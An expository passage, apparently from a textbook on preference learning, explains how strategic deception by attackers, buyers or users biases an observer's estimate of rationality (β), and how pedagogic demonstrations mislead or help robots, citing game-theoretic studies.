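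Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, consider a defender who fits one β to attacks by many people. Most attackers follow softmax honestly, but one is perfectly rational and chooses some of the attacks to mislead the defender. This could happen in a wildlife park, where rangers who find snares usually can't tell which poacher set them.

Since only the total reward matters for the estimate, the deceptive attacker can lower it by choosing bad targets or raise it by choosing good ones. Butler and colleagues prove that the attacker can produce any estimate between two limits. If U(β) is the average reward of a softmax attacker and f is the number of deceptive attacks for each honest one, the limits solve

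(1 + f) · U(estimate) = U(true β) + f · (reward of the worst or best target).

Suppose the honest attackers have β = 2, there are two targets whose rewards differ by 1, and one attack in five is deceptive (f = 0.25). The deceptive attacker can lower the estimate of β to 0.87 but raise it only to 2.25. The honest attackers already choose the better target 88% of the time, so a few more good choices hardly change the average, while a few bad ones change it a lot. When most people are fairly consistent, it is therefore easier to fake carelessness than consistency.

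Under the same assumptions, a defender who fits β = 0.87 and knows that one attack in five may be deceptive can infer that the honest attackers' β is between 0.54 and 2. Butler and colleagues narrow this range by assuming that the deceptive attacker chooses the most profitable deception. Their algorithm tries a value for the honest β, calculates what the deceptive attacker would do, and compares the resulting estimate with the defender's. It then moves the trial value up or down, halving the interval each time. When there are few attacks, it repeats the search for several random samples and keeps the smallest range that includes all the results.

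The defender then chooses the strategy that performs best against the worst β in the range, while also allowing for the rational attacker. In simulations, defenders who ignored the deception lost more as the share of deceptive attacks grew. Those who used the algorithm lost much less, and the deceptive attacker gained less.

These simulations assume that the defender knows every attacker's payoffs and the share of deceptive attacks, and that the deceptive attacker expects a naive defender. Butler and colleagues justify the last assumption with evidence that most people reason only a few steps ahead about what others will do. An attacker who anticipated the countermeasure could choose a different deception, and the calculated range might then no longer include the honest β.

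People can also feign a preference. Butler and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on deceptive attackers concerns a single attacker whose payoffs the defender doesn't know. The same problem arises in trade. Suppose a buyer values a weekly service at 10 units and refuses it when the seller asks for 8. A seller who initially thought the buyer was equally likely to value it at 10 or 5, and who assumes β = 1, now thinks there is an 89% chance that the value is 5. If the seller lowers the price to 4, the buyer gains 6 units a week instead of 2, after giving up only 2 units by refusing once. If the seller already knows that the service is worth 10 to the buyer, the refusal makes the buyer look careless instead.

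Even when an assistant shares the person's goals, the person may have a reason to influence its estimate of β. The assistant in the off-switch example stopped asking after a single early refusal, but it would have kept asking if the person had also approved two actions. A person who knew this might approve two slightly bad actions so that they could still stop a much worse one later. The assistant would then trust the person for longer, but it would overestimate how good the approved actions were.

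### Choosing in order to teach

People may also choose differently under observation because they want to help the observer learn. Suppose a woman is showing a cleaning robot which setting to use. She prefers the quiet setting to the loud one by 0.5 units, but she thinks the robot may be overestimating how much she minds noise, so she demonstrates the loud setting.

If the robot expects ordinary softmax choice with β = 3, its conclusion depends on which possibilities it considers. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to prefer quiet by 0.5 units or by 2. She would make the loud choice with probability 18% in the first case and only 0.25% in the second, so the robot becomes 99% sure that she hardly minds noise. This conclusion is correct, even though the robot doesn't know that she is teaching it.

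If the robot also considers it equally likely that she prefers the loud setting by 0.5 units, her demonstration makes it 82% sure that she does. She meant to show how little she minds noise, but the robot takes it as evidence that she likes noise. If the robot instead already knows that she slightly prefers quiet, and fits β to several such demonstrations, random choice fits better than any positive β, so she appears to have no consistency.

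A robot that expects to be taught can make a different mistake. Suppose it considers only the two strengths of preference for quiet and assumes that a person who hardly minds noise would demonstrate the loud setting. If such a person is just cleaning the floor and not teaching, she picks the quiet setting 82% of the time, and the robot wrongly concludes that she minds noise a lot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan ask which assumption is safer when a robot doesn't know whether a person is teaching. They prove that interpreting the person literally is more robust in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, and their experiments with human data support this.

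Teaching is much more efficient when both sides expect it. According to *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a robot that passively watches a person act alone faces a limit on what it can infer, however rational the person is. In the cleaning example, a perfectly consistent person who isn't teaching always picks the quiet setting, so the robot never learns how much she minds noise. If she teaches and the robot expects it, the robot can learn this from one choice. Lazarski proves that, under certain structural conditions, a single action can fully reveal the person's goal in this kind of assistance game.

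For this to work, the person needs enough distinguishable actions, because a single choice between two settings can't identify one goal among three. She and the robot also have to agree on what each action means. The robot could check by asking whether she was demonstrating or just cleaning, or by comparing the demonstration with what she does when she isn't teaching. If she normally uses the quiet setting, her loud demonstration was probably a lesson, and the robot should estimate her β from her ordinary choices instead.
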